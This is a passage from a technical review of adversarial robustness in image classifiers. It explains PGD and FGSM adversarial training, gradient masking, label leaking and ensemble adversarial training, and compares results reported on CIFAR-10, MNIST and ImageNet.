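| VGG11 | 34.6% → 0.4% | 53.2% → 0.3% | 24.9% → 24.1% |
| ResNet20 | 7.4% → 0.0% | 0.2% → 0.0% | 39.2% → 35.4% |

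Under PGD, both fixed datasets gave higher accuracy than adversarial training on three of the four networks, but AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every network trained on them to below 1%. The optimised datasets failed in the same way on MNIST, where a small network had about 97% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3 and 0% under AutoAttack. The accuracy of an adversarially trained version fell only from 95.8% to 88.8%.

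The cause was gradient masking. Networks trained on either kind of dataset became extremely confident on nearly every test image, which left PGD with almost no gradient to follow on the images they classified correctly. The loss on misclassified images kept growing during training. Adversarial training lowered the loss on both groups. Here the training data alone masked the gradients, an effect researchers had mostly blamed on unusual model designs, such as random or non-differentiable layers.

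This does not quite refute the 48% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, because the budgets are very different. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by up to 8/255 can produce a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about seven times the ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Tsilivis and colleagues found similar failures under an ℓ2 attack on the dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had published, but they say this happens once the perturbation is large enough, so some resistance to small changes may well be real.

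*Not So Robust after All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2024) later retested networks trained on robust datasets and compared them with the source networks, the adversarially trained networks used to build those datasets. For a ResNet-50 whose source network was trained against ℓ2 attacks, the retest nearly reproduced the original figures, with 48.3% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and 20.2% at 0.5, compared with 82% and 75% for the source network. Under an ℓ∞ attack at 0.025 (about 6/255), the new network had 16.8% accuracy and its source had 54%. Using a source network trained against ℓ∞ attacks did not help, as the new network had 15.5% accuracy under the same attack and its source had 68.3%.

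Garaev and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ attacks are especially dangerous, but much of the difference between their ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results is probably due to budget size. An ℓ∞ change of 0.025 can be more than five times as large, measured in the ℓ2 norm, as an ℓ2 change of 0.25. Their DeepFool results also look wrong for the stated budget. They list an accuracy of about 13% for an adversarially trained network at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, whereas accuracy was 82% after 1,000 steps of PGD at that budget. DeepFool has no built-in budget, so it may have made changes larger than 0.25.

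### Why the robustness does not carry over

More recent work suggests that masked gradients are only part of the problem. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, built their own robust version of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-50 on it. With perturbations of up to 3/255, the network had 42.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. These figures are probably too high, since the attack had to produce a particular wrong class. Ordinary PGD defeated the network at 8/255, so the network's gradients still guided attacks well.

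Crawford and colleagues tested whether the network had learned only robust features but had irregular blind spots that adversarial training would have removed. They trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting points. An attack that exploits a blind spot in one network should have little effect on the others, whereas one that changes a feature they have all learned from the data should shift their predictions too. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks left the other networks' predictions nearly unchanged, so most exploited shared features.

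Those features appear to be non-robust ones that had come back. Crawford and colleagues used the new network to build a second dataset by the same procedure, and its images looked much more like those made with an ordinary network than those made with a robust one. They argue that robust features partly consist of useful non-robust ones, so a network trained normally on the "robust" images can still learn the non-robust parts. If so, the data do not determine which features a network will use, and a developer cannot rule out non-robust ones by choosing the dataset in advance. Renewed attacks avoid this problem because they target whichever features the current network has learned.

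## PGD adversarial training and the direct comparison

Regenerating adversarial examples during training helps only if the attack is good at finding the current network's weak points, so PGD adversarial training runs a much stronger attack than FGSM on every batch. Mądry and colleagues developed the method by defining what a robust model should achieve, then looking for an attack and a training procedure that could achieve it.

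### The min-max objective

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unaltered inputs. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter each input first, and chose the parameters θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the perturbation set, δ is one of the changes it allows, and E is the average over inputs and their labels. The inner problem, the max, is to find the change that raises the loss most while the model is held fixed, which is what an attacker tries to do. The outer problem, the min, is to adjust θ so that this highest loss is as low as possible on average. Minimising the maximum risk is an old idea, which the statistician Abraham Wald wrote about in 1945.

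The adversarial risk behind RAD has a similar structure, but here the attacker can alter every input and tries to raise the same loss that the developer tries to lower.

A low value of this objective rules out successful attacks. A cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means that the model gives the correct label a probability above 50%, so if the highest loss within the perturbation set is below 0.69 for an image, no allowed change can make the model misclassify it. But an attack can't confirm that the highest loss is below 0.69, because it only shows that the highest loss is at least as large as the one it found. A low loss on the training images also doesn't guarantee a low loss on new ones.

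The objective has no separate term for clean data, and one isn't strictly necessary. Leaving an image unchanged is always allowed, so its worst-case loss is at least as high as its clean loss, and reducing the worst-case loss also limits the clean loss. FGSM training fits the same objective if one treats the loss in the inner problem as linear. Mądry and colleagues replace every training image with its attacked copy in FGSM training too.

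### The training loop

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. Take a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, taking seven steps of 2 levels from a random starting point.
3. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the attacked images, leaving out the clean ones.
4. Return to step 1 and attack the next batch using the new θ.

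In seven steps of 2 levels, a pixel can move a total of 14 levels. A pixel that starts at its clean value can reach the limit in four steps, which leaves three for changing direction. Training on MNIST used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack ran only once per image in each batch, because an image gets a new random starting point the next time it comes up.

The extra steps make training much more computationally intensive. An ordinary update needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Each attack step also needs a forward and a backward pass, so training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. The multiple is 2 for FGSM, 8 for the CIFAR-10 settings and 41 for the MNIST settings.

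This rule slightly overestimates the compute needed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note that an attack needs gradients only for the image and not for the parameters, which roughly halves the compute for its backward passes. They count an ordinary update as equivalent to 3 forward passes and an attack step as equivalent to 2. Seven-step training then takes (7 × 2 + 3) / 3, or about 5.7, times as much compute as ordinary training. Their own procedure, which used ten steps and a loss that also compares the model's outputs on clean and attacked images, took about 9 times as much.

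### Why training can treat the attacked images as fixed

Every change to θ also changes which input is worst, yet step 3 treats the attacked images as if they were ordinary data. The justification is a result from optimisation theory, Danskin's theorem. Write φ(θ) for the highest value of a function g(θ, δ) over all allowed δ. If a single change δ* gives that highest value, and g is smooth enough in θ, then

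∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

So the developer can find the worst δ, hold it still and differentiate.

A small example shows why this works. Let g = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −5 and 5. For θ = 3, the worst δ is 3 and g is 4.5. If θ falls to 2.9, the worst δ moves to 2.9 and g becomes 4.205. Keeping δ at 3 would have given 4.2, almost the same value, because g is flat at its peak and a small change in δ barely affects it there. When the worst δ lies at the edge of the budget, it usually stays there after a small change in θ.

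Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because ReLU units have a kink at zero and so the loss is not smooth everywhere. Mądry and colleagues argue that this should not matter in practice, since training will almost never land exactly on a kink.

A more serious problem is that PGD may stop at a local peak. Mądry and colleagues answer that this peak is still the highest point in some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. The update then lowers the loss on a real adversarial example, but not necessarily the worst-case loss over the whole perturbation set, and a bad enough local solution can stop training altogether. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the attacker maximises max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1. The best choice is x′ = 1, but the function is flat for negative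 x′, and an attack that gets stuck there can produce a training gradient of zero.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes another objection, raised by Latorre and colleagues. If several changes to an image tie for the highest loss, following the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose a model has two parameters, and two attacked versions of an image have the same loss but different gradients, (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step in the direction (−2, −1) lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 1, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering only the second parameter would have reduced both losses. The paper describes a remedy that combines the gradients from several attacked versions.

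Mądry and colleagues claim that moving the network's parameters θ against the gradient at any one of the worst inputs lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient isn't zero. Their proof shows that this loss rises when θ moves along the gradient. If several inputs tie for the highest loss, that doesn't imply that the worst-case loss falls when θ moves the opposite way. Exact ties may be rare in real networks, but near-ties seem to be common, and a training step of ordinary size could easily lower the loss at one of these inputs while raising it at another.

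The case for the method is therefore mostly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also concludes that the theorem does not strictly apply but that training on PGD examples works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

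### How much PGD might miss

If PGD often missed much worse inputs, training on its output would not train the network against them. The experiment with 100,000 random starts suggests that PGD does not often miss such inputs. Mądry and colleagues plotted the final losses for five images from each dataset, on both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, and found no extreme outliers. Most of the increase in loss came within a few steps.

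The endpoints of the PGD runs were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the directions from the clean image to different endpoints were nearly perpendicular. The loss dipped between two endpoints but stayed well above the loss at a random point. If the peaks are all of similar height, a single run from a random start gives a fair estimate of the worst loss, and a network that resists PGD should also resist most other gradient attacks.

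Mądry and colleagues got a similar result when they attacked their CIFAR-10 network using a different loss, based on the gap between class scores. The network had 46.8% accuracy, compared with 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

This is still not proof, because a high but narrow peak could exist if very few starting points lead to it. Seeing none in 100,000 runs suggests only that fewer than about 3 starting points in 100,000 lead to such a peak for that image, and a different attack might reach it more easily. When an image is close to the decision boundary, peaks of similar height can also differ in whether they cause an error. On MNIST, the trained network's accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40-step PGD, 90.4% against 40-step PGD with 20 restarts, and 89.3% against 100-step PGD with 20 restarts.

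PGD can also fail badly when the gradients are misleading, and PGD training can produce such gradients. The MNIST network learned to use only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each of which sets pixel values below some threshold to zero. This is a sensible defence against small changes to every pixel, but a pixel set to zero has no gradient. When Mądry and colleagues limited the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel, PGD found few adversarial examples, even at budgets large enough to change the true digit. An attack that used only the network's predictions, not its gradients, showed that the network was much weaker than it had appeared under PGD.

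### FGSM training against PGD training

Mądry and colleagues trained the same two CIFAR-10 networks, one simple and one wide, separately on clean images, FGSM images and 7-step PGD images. The wide network has ten times as many filters per layer. All attacks in the table are white-box with ε = 8.

| Network | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
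| Simple | Clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

On the wide network, FGSM training gives 95.1% accuracy against FGSM attacks, compared with 56.1% for PGD training. Under 20-step PGD, the FGSM-trained network gets every image wrong, while the PGD-trained network gets nearly half of them right. Even the ordinary network, trained without adversarial examples, does slightly better than the FGSM-trained one under this attack, with 3.5% accuracy.

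The 95.1% accuracy is suspicious because it is higher than the same network's accuracy on clean images, which means the attack was making images easier to classify. The network had overfitted to the narrow range of changes that FGSM produces.

Both methods replaced all the clean images with adversarial ones and regenerated them throughout training, so this experiment compares the attacks and doesn't test the effect of mixing in clean data. The difference between 0.0% and 45.8% comes from the stronger attack, PGD, which took more steps than FGSM and, unlike FGSM, started from a random point. The result is specific to a fairly large budget. At small budgets, where FGSM comes close to PGD, Mądry and colleagues consider FGSM a reasonable training attack.

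FGSM training did give some protection against attackers without access to the network. Mądry and colleagues built 7-step PGD images on a separately trained ordinary copy of the wide network. On these images, a second ordinary network had 0.0% accuracy, the FGSM-trained network 56.5% and the PGD-trained network 86.0%. But the protection from FGSM training depends on the attacker not knowing how the developer trained the network. When they built the PGD images on a separate FGSM-trained copy, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy fell to 0.0%. The PGD-trained network had 64.2% accuracy on images built on a separate PGD-trained copy.

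### One-step training with clean images in the mix

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on half-clean batches with a one-step attack, and the model is evidence that leaving out clean images is not the only reason FGSM training fails. They tested it with the multi-step version of the least-likely-class attack and with the basic iterative method, which is much like PGD but starts from the clean image. Both attacks change each pixel by one level per step, for up to 20 steps at the largest budget.

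| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely class, multi-step | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Least likely class, multi-step | Mixed, one-step | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Mixed, one-step | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Under the least-likely-class attack at ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy from 0.7% to 1.5%, a gain of about 400 images in a validation set of 50,000. At ε = 2, the gain was nearly six points, still much smaller than the gain of more than 40 points under the one-step attack. Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained model did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every ε tested.

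The accuracies of 23–26% under the basic method don't show real robustness at ε = 16. The least-likely-class attack has the same budget and fools the same models on nearly every image, so the basic method must be missing many adversarial examples.

One-step training therefore still failed when clean images were included. The experiment can't show whether the clean images helped or hurt slightly, because the table includes no model trained only on attacked images. But the same kind of failure occurred with and without clean data, on two very different datasets, which suggests that the weak attack was the main cause.

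Kurakin and colleagues found some reassurance in the fact that multi-step attacks transferred less well between their models than one-step attacks. Of the FGSM images that fooled one ordinarily trained Inception v3, 56% also fooled another, compared with 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the multi-step least-likely-class attack. An attacker without access to the adversarially trained model might therefore have to rely on one-step attacks, which it resists. But multi-step attacks do not always transfer less well. With Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, FGSM images made on one ordinarily trained copy reduced another's accuracy to 21.3%, while multi-step PGD images reduced it to 0%.

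### Why multi-step training failed at first

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step adversarial examples, but the model did not become robust, its clean accuracy fell significantly, and training took a lot of computation. A year later, Mądry and colleagues reported that multi-step training worked.

Both papers point to the size of the network. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that much larger models might be needed to resist such a wide range of inputs. They used one-step training on versions of Inception v3 from half to twice the normal width and found that wider models were more robust. Even the widest models were far less accurate under multi-step attacks than on clean images.

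Mądry and colleagues explain why network size should matter. A simple boundary may separate the clean points of two classes but still cut through the boxes of allowed changes around those points. Separating the boxes can take a much more complicated boundary, which a small network may be unable to represent. Their smallest MNIST networks learned to classify clean digits, but when trained with PGD they predicted the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10, widening the network raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, though accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose by only about two points.

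Other differences besides size probably contributed. ImageNet has a thousand classes instead of ten, and Kurakin and colleagues used budgets of up to 16 levels instead of 8. Their usual recipe also gave attacked images less weight, and their multi-step attacks did not start from random points. They published no figures for the failed runs, so it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered. Later networks did become robust on ImageNet, usually at a budget of 4 levels, so large photographs did not make failure inevitable.

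### Current results and the role of data

PGD training solved the min-max problem much better on the training data than on new images. Mądry and colleagues' wide network had an average loss of 0.0218 on attacked training images, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct label. But it misclassified half of the test images under the same 7-step attack, a gap that more training data might reduce.

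By 2023, the best CIFAR-10 networks had reached 70.69% and then 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Their training attack was nearly the same as the one from 2017, with ten steps instead of seven, each of size 2/255, but the training data were very different. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the new network trained on 500 million samples, with seven generated images for every real one.

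To decide how to spend their computing budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained over 200 networks and fitted formulas to the results. One has the form

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is a floor that neither can lower. Better synthetic images, meaning ones that resemble real images more closely, reduce both B and E. The formula implies that a larger network helps less and less if the data do not grow too. With good synthetic data, the best plan was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

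They concluded that the network behind the 70.69% result was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59%. So about one point of their three-point gain came from dividing the budget better, and the other two came with a larger budget. Another network trained on synthetic images alone reached 71.7%, which suggests that good generated data can almost entirely replace real images.

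In July 2026, *VanillaBench* reported that the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on clean images. A figure caption in the paper gives 64% as the top of the range, but the text contradicts it. The top entry uses MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations in its internal features. It has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network and is probably built on it. The newest model on the list dates from 2024, so either progress on this benchmark has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting to it.

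MeanSparse also holds the ImageNet record, with 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.80% on clean images. Extra data can't explain much of the progress there, because 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* use none. Network size may explain more, since *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that larger models are generally more robust on ImageNet.

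More computation alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Training their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The ceiling may reflect the test as much as the networks. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified, and they often misclassified them too. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90%. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and that some of these clearly showed a different one. Excluding the 727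 images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three people are a small sample, but the result suggests that attacks within even the standard budget of 8/255 sometimes break the rule that an attack must not change the correct label.

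## Why a weak training attack can give false robustness

Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, but misclassified every image under PGD. The high accuracy under FGSM may come from label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the correct label. It may also come from gradient masking, in which training distorts the loss so that the one-step attack moves in a harmless direction; this can happen even when label leaking is prevented.

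### Label leaking

FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss it is designed to increase, so its perturbation depends on that label. Take a classifier that separates sevens from threes with a single score, where a positive score means "seven". FGSM moves every pixel of a seven in the direction that lowers the score and every pixel of a three in the direction that raises it, whatever the model currently predicts. A neural network can learn to detect which kind of perturbation is present and predict the matching class, even when the digit is hard to recognise.

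Kurakin and colleagues discovered this effect on ImageNet. They trained and tested one model with FGSM, and another with the one-step attack that moves towards the least likely class. The table gives accuracy at each budget, in brightness levels:

| Attack for training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
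| One-step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At ε = 8, the FGSM-trained model classified about 6,000 more of the 50,000 validation images correctly after the attack than before it.

Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an attacked image made using the correct label but misclassifies the one made without it. By this definition, Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network leaked at most 79 of the 10,000 test labels. That was too few to raise accuracy on attacked images above accuracy on clean images for most perturbation sizes, which explains why the effect had gone unnoticed.

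One-step attacks that don't use the correct label prevent label leaking. For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the correct label with the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. For training, they recommend moving the input towards the least likely class or a random one. The perturbation then contains only information the model already had. Multi-step attacks also prevented label leaking, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable.

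Replacing FGSM with a least-likely-class or random-class attack may weaken the training attack. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) found that FGSM was more effective than either one against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so it used FGSM for training.

A network can also be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones when the training attack never uses the correct label. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on the least-likely-class attack. The network had 92.3% accuracy on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM at ε = 16, although it had never trained on FGSM images. In a smaller network trained the same way, they found that the gradient changed direction very close to the clean image. Once FGSM had moved the pixels by more than about one level, the new gradient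 pointed slightly against the original one, so moving further in the FGSM direction lowered the loss again. If this explanation is right, the high accuracy comes from a distorted gradient, and the network does not need to recognise the attack's pattern.

### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how one-step training can produce such gradients. The developer wants a low loss on the worst input in the perturbation set, but training only lowers the loss on x′, the input that the one-step attack returns. Two very different models can achieve that:

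- A robust model, for which L(θ, x′, y) and the highest loss in the perturbation set are both close to zero.
- A model for which L(θ, x′, y) is far below the highest loss, because the attack has missed the harmful inputs.

Tramèr and colleagues call the second a degenerate solution. It is possible because the parameters θ determine both the image the attack produces and the loss on that image, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack.

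A single pixel is enough to show how. Suppose that the attacker may change it by up to 8 levels and that the loss depends on the change as follows, with straight lines between the points:

| Change in the pixel | −8 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The loss rises with brightness at the pixel's clean value, so FGSM brightens the pixel by 8 levels. This lowers the loss from 0.3 to 0.1, which makes the image easier to classify. Training on the clean and FGSM images then changes the model little, because both losses are already low. But darkening the pixel by 8 levels raises the loss to 2.0, at which the model assigns the correct label a probability of only 14%. A ripple in the loss two levels wide is enough to make FGSM miss this.

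Tramèr and colleagues found that FGSM-like images built on an adversarially trained model fooled other models less often than those built on an ordinary model. If the adversarially trained model had only learned to resist one kind of perturbation, its images should have fooled other models about as often as before. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassified 43.8% of one-step images built on an ordinary Inception v4, but only 36.4% of those built on Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3. The ordinary Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images.

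This kind of gradient masking arises without anyone designing it. The gradient predicts the loss poorly a few levels away, even though it isn't close to zero and the attacker can compute it exactly.

The masking develops during training. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained a large CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and compared its loss under FGSM and PGD at ε = 8/255. The two losses were similar after 4,000 training steps, but after 60,000 the loss under PGD was much higher. With PGD training, the two losses stayed close throughout. When such a gap opens suddenly, the change is known as catastrophic overfitting.

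Vivek and Babu also found that the average loss under FGSM rose steadily with ε in the PGD-trained network but not in the FGSM-trained one. A loss that does not rise steadily is a warning sign, and a developer can check for it without running a multi-step attack.

### Measurements on Inception v3

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate solution in the adversarially trained Inception v3, which had been trained with the least-likely-class attack to avoid perturbations that leak the correct label. On 1,000 random test images, they measured the one-step attack's loss as a share of the loss found by a multi-step attack, which they used as an estimate of the unknown maximum. The share was 19% on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. For Inception ResNet v2, another large image classifier, adversarial training lowered it from 17% to 8%. The shares of the true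 maximum may be lower still, since the multi-step attack can also miss the worst input.

They next compared the directions of the one-step and multi-step perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average fell from 0.13 on the ordinary model to 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. An Inception v3 image has about 268,000 values, and two random patterns of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. The one-step attack on the ordinary model therefore had a good deal in common with the multi-step one, and adversarial training removed most of the resemblance.

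The loss must bend sharply within the budget, because the average size of its gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17 and yet the one-step attack did much worse. On a straight slope, a steeper gradient would have made the same step gain more. A flat loss could also make a one-step attack gain little, and the two attacks might then take different directions because there was almost no slope to follow, but a flat loss has small gradients and the average gradient grew. Plots of the loss around individual images also showed strong curvature close to the clean image.

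Individual images varied widely around these averages. Tramèr and colleagues took 500 correctly classified images and searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that followed the gradient and fooled the model. At budgets of 10 levels or more, they found none for about 80% of the images on the adversarially trained model. For most of the others, they found at least 90. So the masking probably affected most images strongly but left a minority easy to attack.

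### Testing with other models and a random first step

If adversarial images transferred from another model cause more errors than a direct attack, the direct attack must be missing adversarial examples, as it was on Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network. Tramèr and colleagues made this comparison for four ImageNet models, using 10,000 images and a budget of 16 levels. The table gives error rates, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack. All the attacks push towards the least likely class. The transferred column gives the result for the most damaging source model.

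| Model | Clean | One-step | One-step, transferred | Random start, then one step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

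The direct one-step attack is far stronger than the transferred one against ordinary models, as expected, but weaker against adversarially trained models. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 22.0% on clean images, 26.6% under its own one-step attack, and 36.3% on images transferred from Inception v4. The transferred images therefore raised the error rate about three times as much as the direct attack. Kurakin and colleagues had expected resistance to one-step attacks to carry over to attackers without access to the model, but it did so only partly.

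If the distortion is confined to a small region around the clean image, an attacker can step out of that region before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' random-start attack does this in two moves:

1. Move each pixel up or down at random by α, half of the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the new image and move each pixel by the remaining ε − α in the direction it indicates.

With a budget of 16 levels, each move is 8 levels. Moves in opposite directions cancel out, so the attack leaves many pixels at their clean values. It still raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% with only one gradient computation.

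The one-pixel example shows why. Suppose the random move darkens the pixel by 4 levels. From there, the loss rises as the pixel gets darker, so the attack continues to −8 and reaches the loss of 2.0. A two-step attack starts at the clean value, follows the misleading slope to +4, then reverses and ends at 0. The same thing seems to have happened on the adversarially trained Inception v3, where a random direction was a better first step than the model's own gradient and the random-start attack beat the two-step attack by 6.5 points. On Inception ResNet v2, however, the two-step attack was slightly stronger.

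The random move also strengthened the attack on the ordinary models, so gradients at clean images are somewhat misleading even without adversarial training. But it made the attack transfer less well. Images built this way on Inception v4 caused a 31.4% error rate on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 36.3% without the random move.

Experiments on MNIST separate gradient masking from label leaking more clearly. Tramèr and colleagues trained several networks with a version of FGSM that uses the model's predicted label, so the perturbation could not leak the correct one. One network's error rate was 4.3% under this attack and 40.6% when the attack had a random start. They then trained the same network with dropout on its input, which removes a random fifth of the pixels at each training step. The error rates were 11.6% and 11.1%, so the random start no longer made the attack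 stronger. Removing random pixels probably made the training perturbations more varied and harder to steer in a harmless direction. But input dropout did little for the other MNIST networks, and earlier research had found that it significantly reduces accuracy on ImageNet.

Training on the random-start attack was not enough either. An MNIST network trained this way had over 90% accuracy under that attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

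### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy is to build some of the training examples on other models, whose parameters stay fixed. The model in training can't make those examples weaker by bending its own loss. They call this ensemble adversarial training, and it works like this:

1. Train one or more models normally and freeze them.
2. For each batch, choose a source at random from the frozen models and the model now in training.
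3. Build one-step adversarial examples on that source and put them in place of half of the clean images.
4. Update only the model in training, then return to step 2.

They trained two versions of Inception v3, one with a frozen Inception v3 and a frozen ResNet, and the other with those two plus a frozen Inception ResNet v2. They also trained an Inception ResNet v2 with two frozen models. The perturbations from frozen models never change, so they can be computed once before training. Each batch therefore takes less computation on average than in ordinary one-step adversarial training. But training took longer overall, with 280 passes through the data for Inception v3 instead of 187.

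Training on stored attacks protects poorly against an attacker who can target the retrained model, but ensemble adversarial training is designed only to resist attackers who must build their images on a different model.

For such attackers, Tramèr and colleagues give a bound on how far the loss under a future attack can differ from the training loss. It holds with probability at least 1 − p:

difference ≤ disc + 2R + O(√(ln(1/p) / N)).

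N is the number of training examples. R measures how flexible the class of models is and shrinks as N grows. The important term is disc, the average discrepancy between each training attack and the future one. For any two models, we can measure how often they agree on images from a training attack and how often they agree on images from the future attack. The discrepancy for that training attack is the largest gap between these two rates that any pair of models can produce.

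The bound therefore assumes that the future attack resembles the training attacks. In particular, if one model resists the training attacks better than another, it should also resist the future attack better. Tramèr and colleagues summarise the condition as requiring that the future attack is not "much stronger" on average than the training attacks.

For large networks, the bound is probably too loose to be useful. If a network can tell the two attacks apart, some pair of networks could agree on every image from the training attack and disagree on every image from the future one. The discrepancy would then be 1, its largest possible value. Label leaking suggests that networks are good at recognising attack patterns. Tramèr and colleagues say that strong guarantees seem out of reach at the scale of ImageNet, and rely on experiments instead.

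### Results against transferred attacks

The test of the method used adversarial images built by running five attacks on each of three models not used in training, and on all three together. The last column gives the highest error rate from these 20 combinations.

| Model | Training | Clean | Own one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
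| Inception v3 | One-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two frozen models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three frozen models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two frozen models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training lowered the worst error rate under transferred attacks by about 7 points on both architectures, but raised the error rate on clean images by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Using a third frozen model when training Inception v3 made little difference against transferred attacks, so most of the benefit came from using examples that the model being trained couldn't influence, rather than from their variety.

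The models did worse against their own one-step attack, partly because they had trained on it less. Their gradients had also become more informative. The one-step attack now reached 13% and 18% of the multi-step loss on the two Inception v3 models, up from 7%. A two-step attack also beat the random-start attack again.

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial examples, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on attacked images. The organisers had chosen easy images, and the model classified 97.9% of them correctly without an attack. Average accuracy also hid poor results against particular attacks. The eventual winner, a different defence, averaged 95.3% in the final but fell to 11.8% on some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, at least 53.6% against every attack, randomly altered images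 before passing them to the ensemble-trained model.

### Stronger attacks on ensemble-trained models

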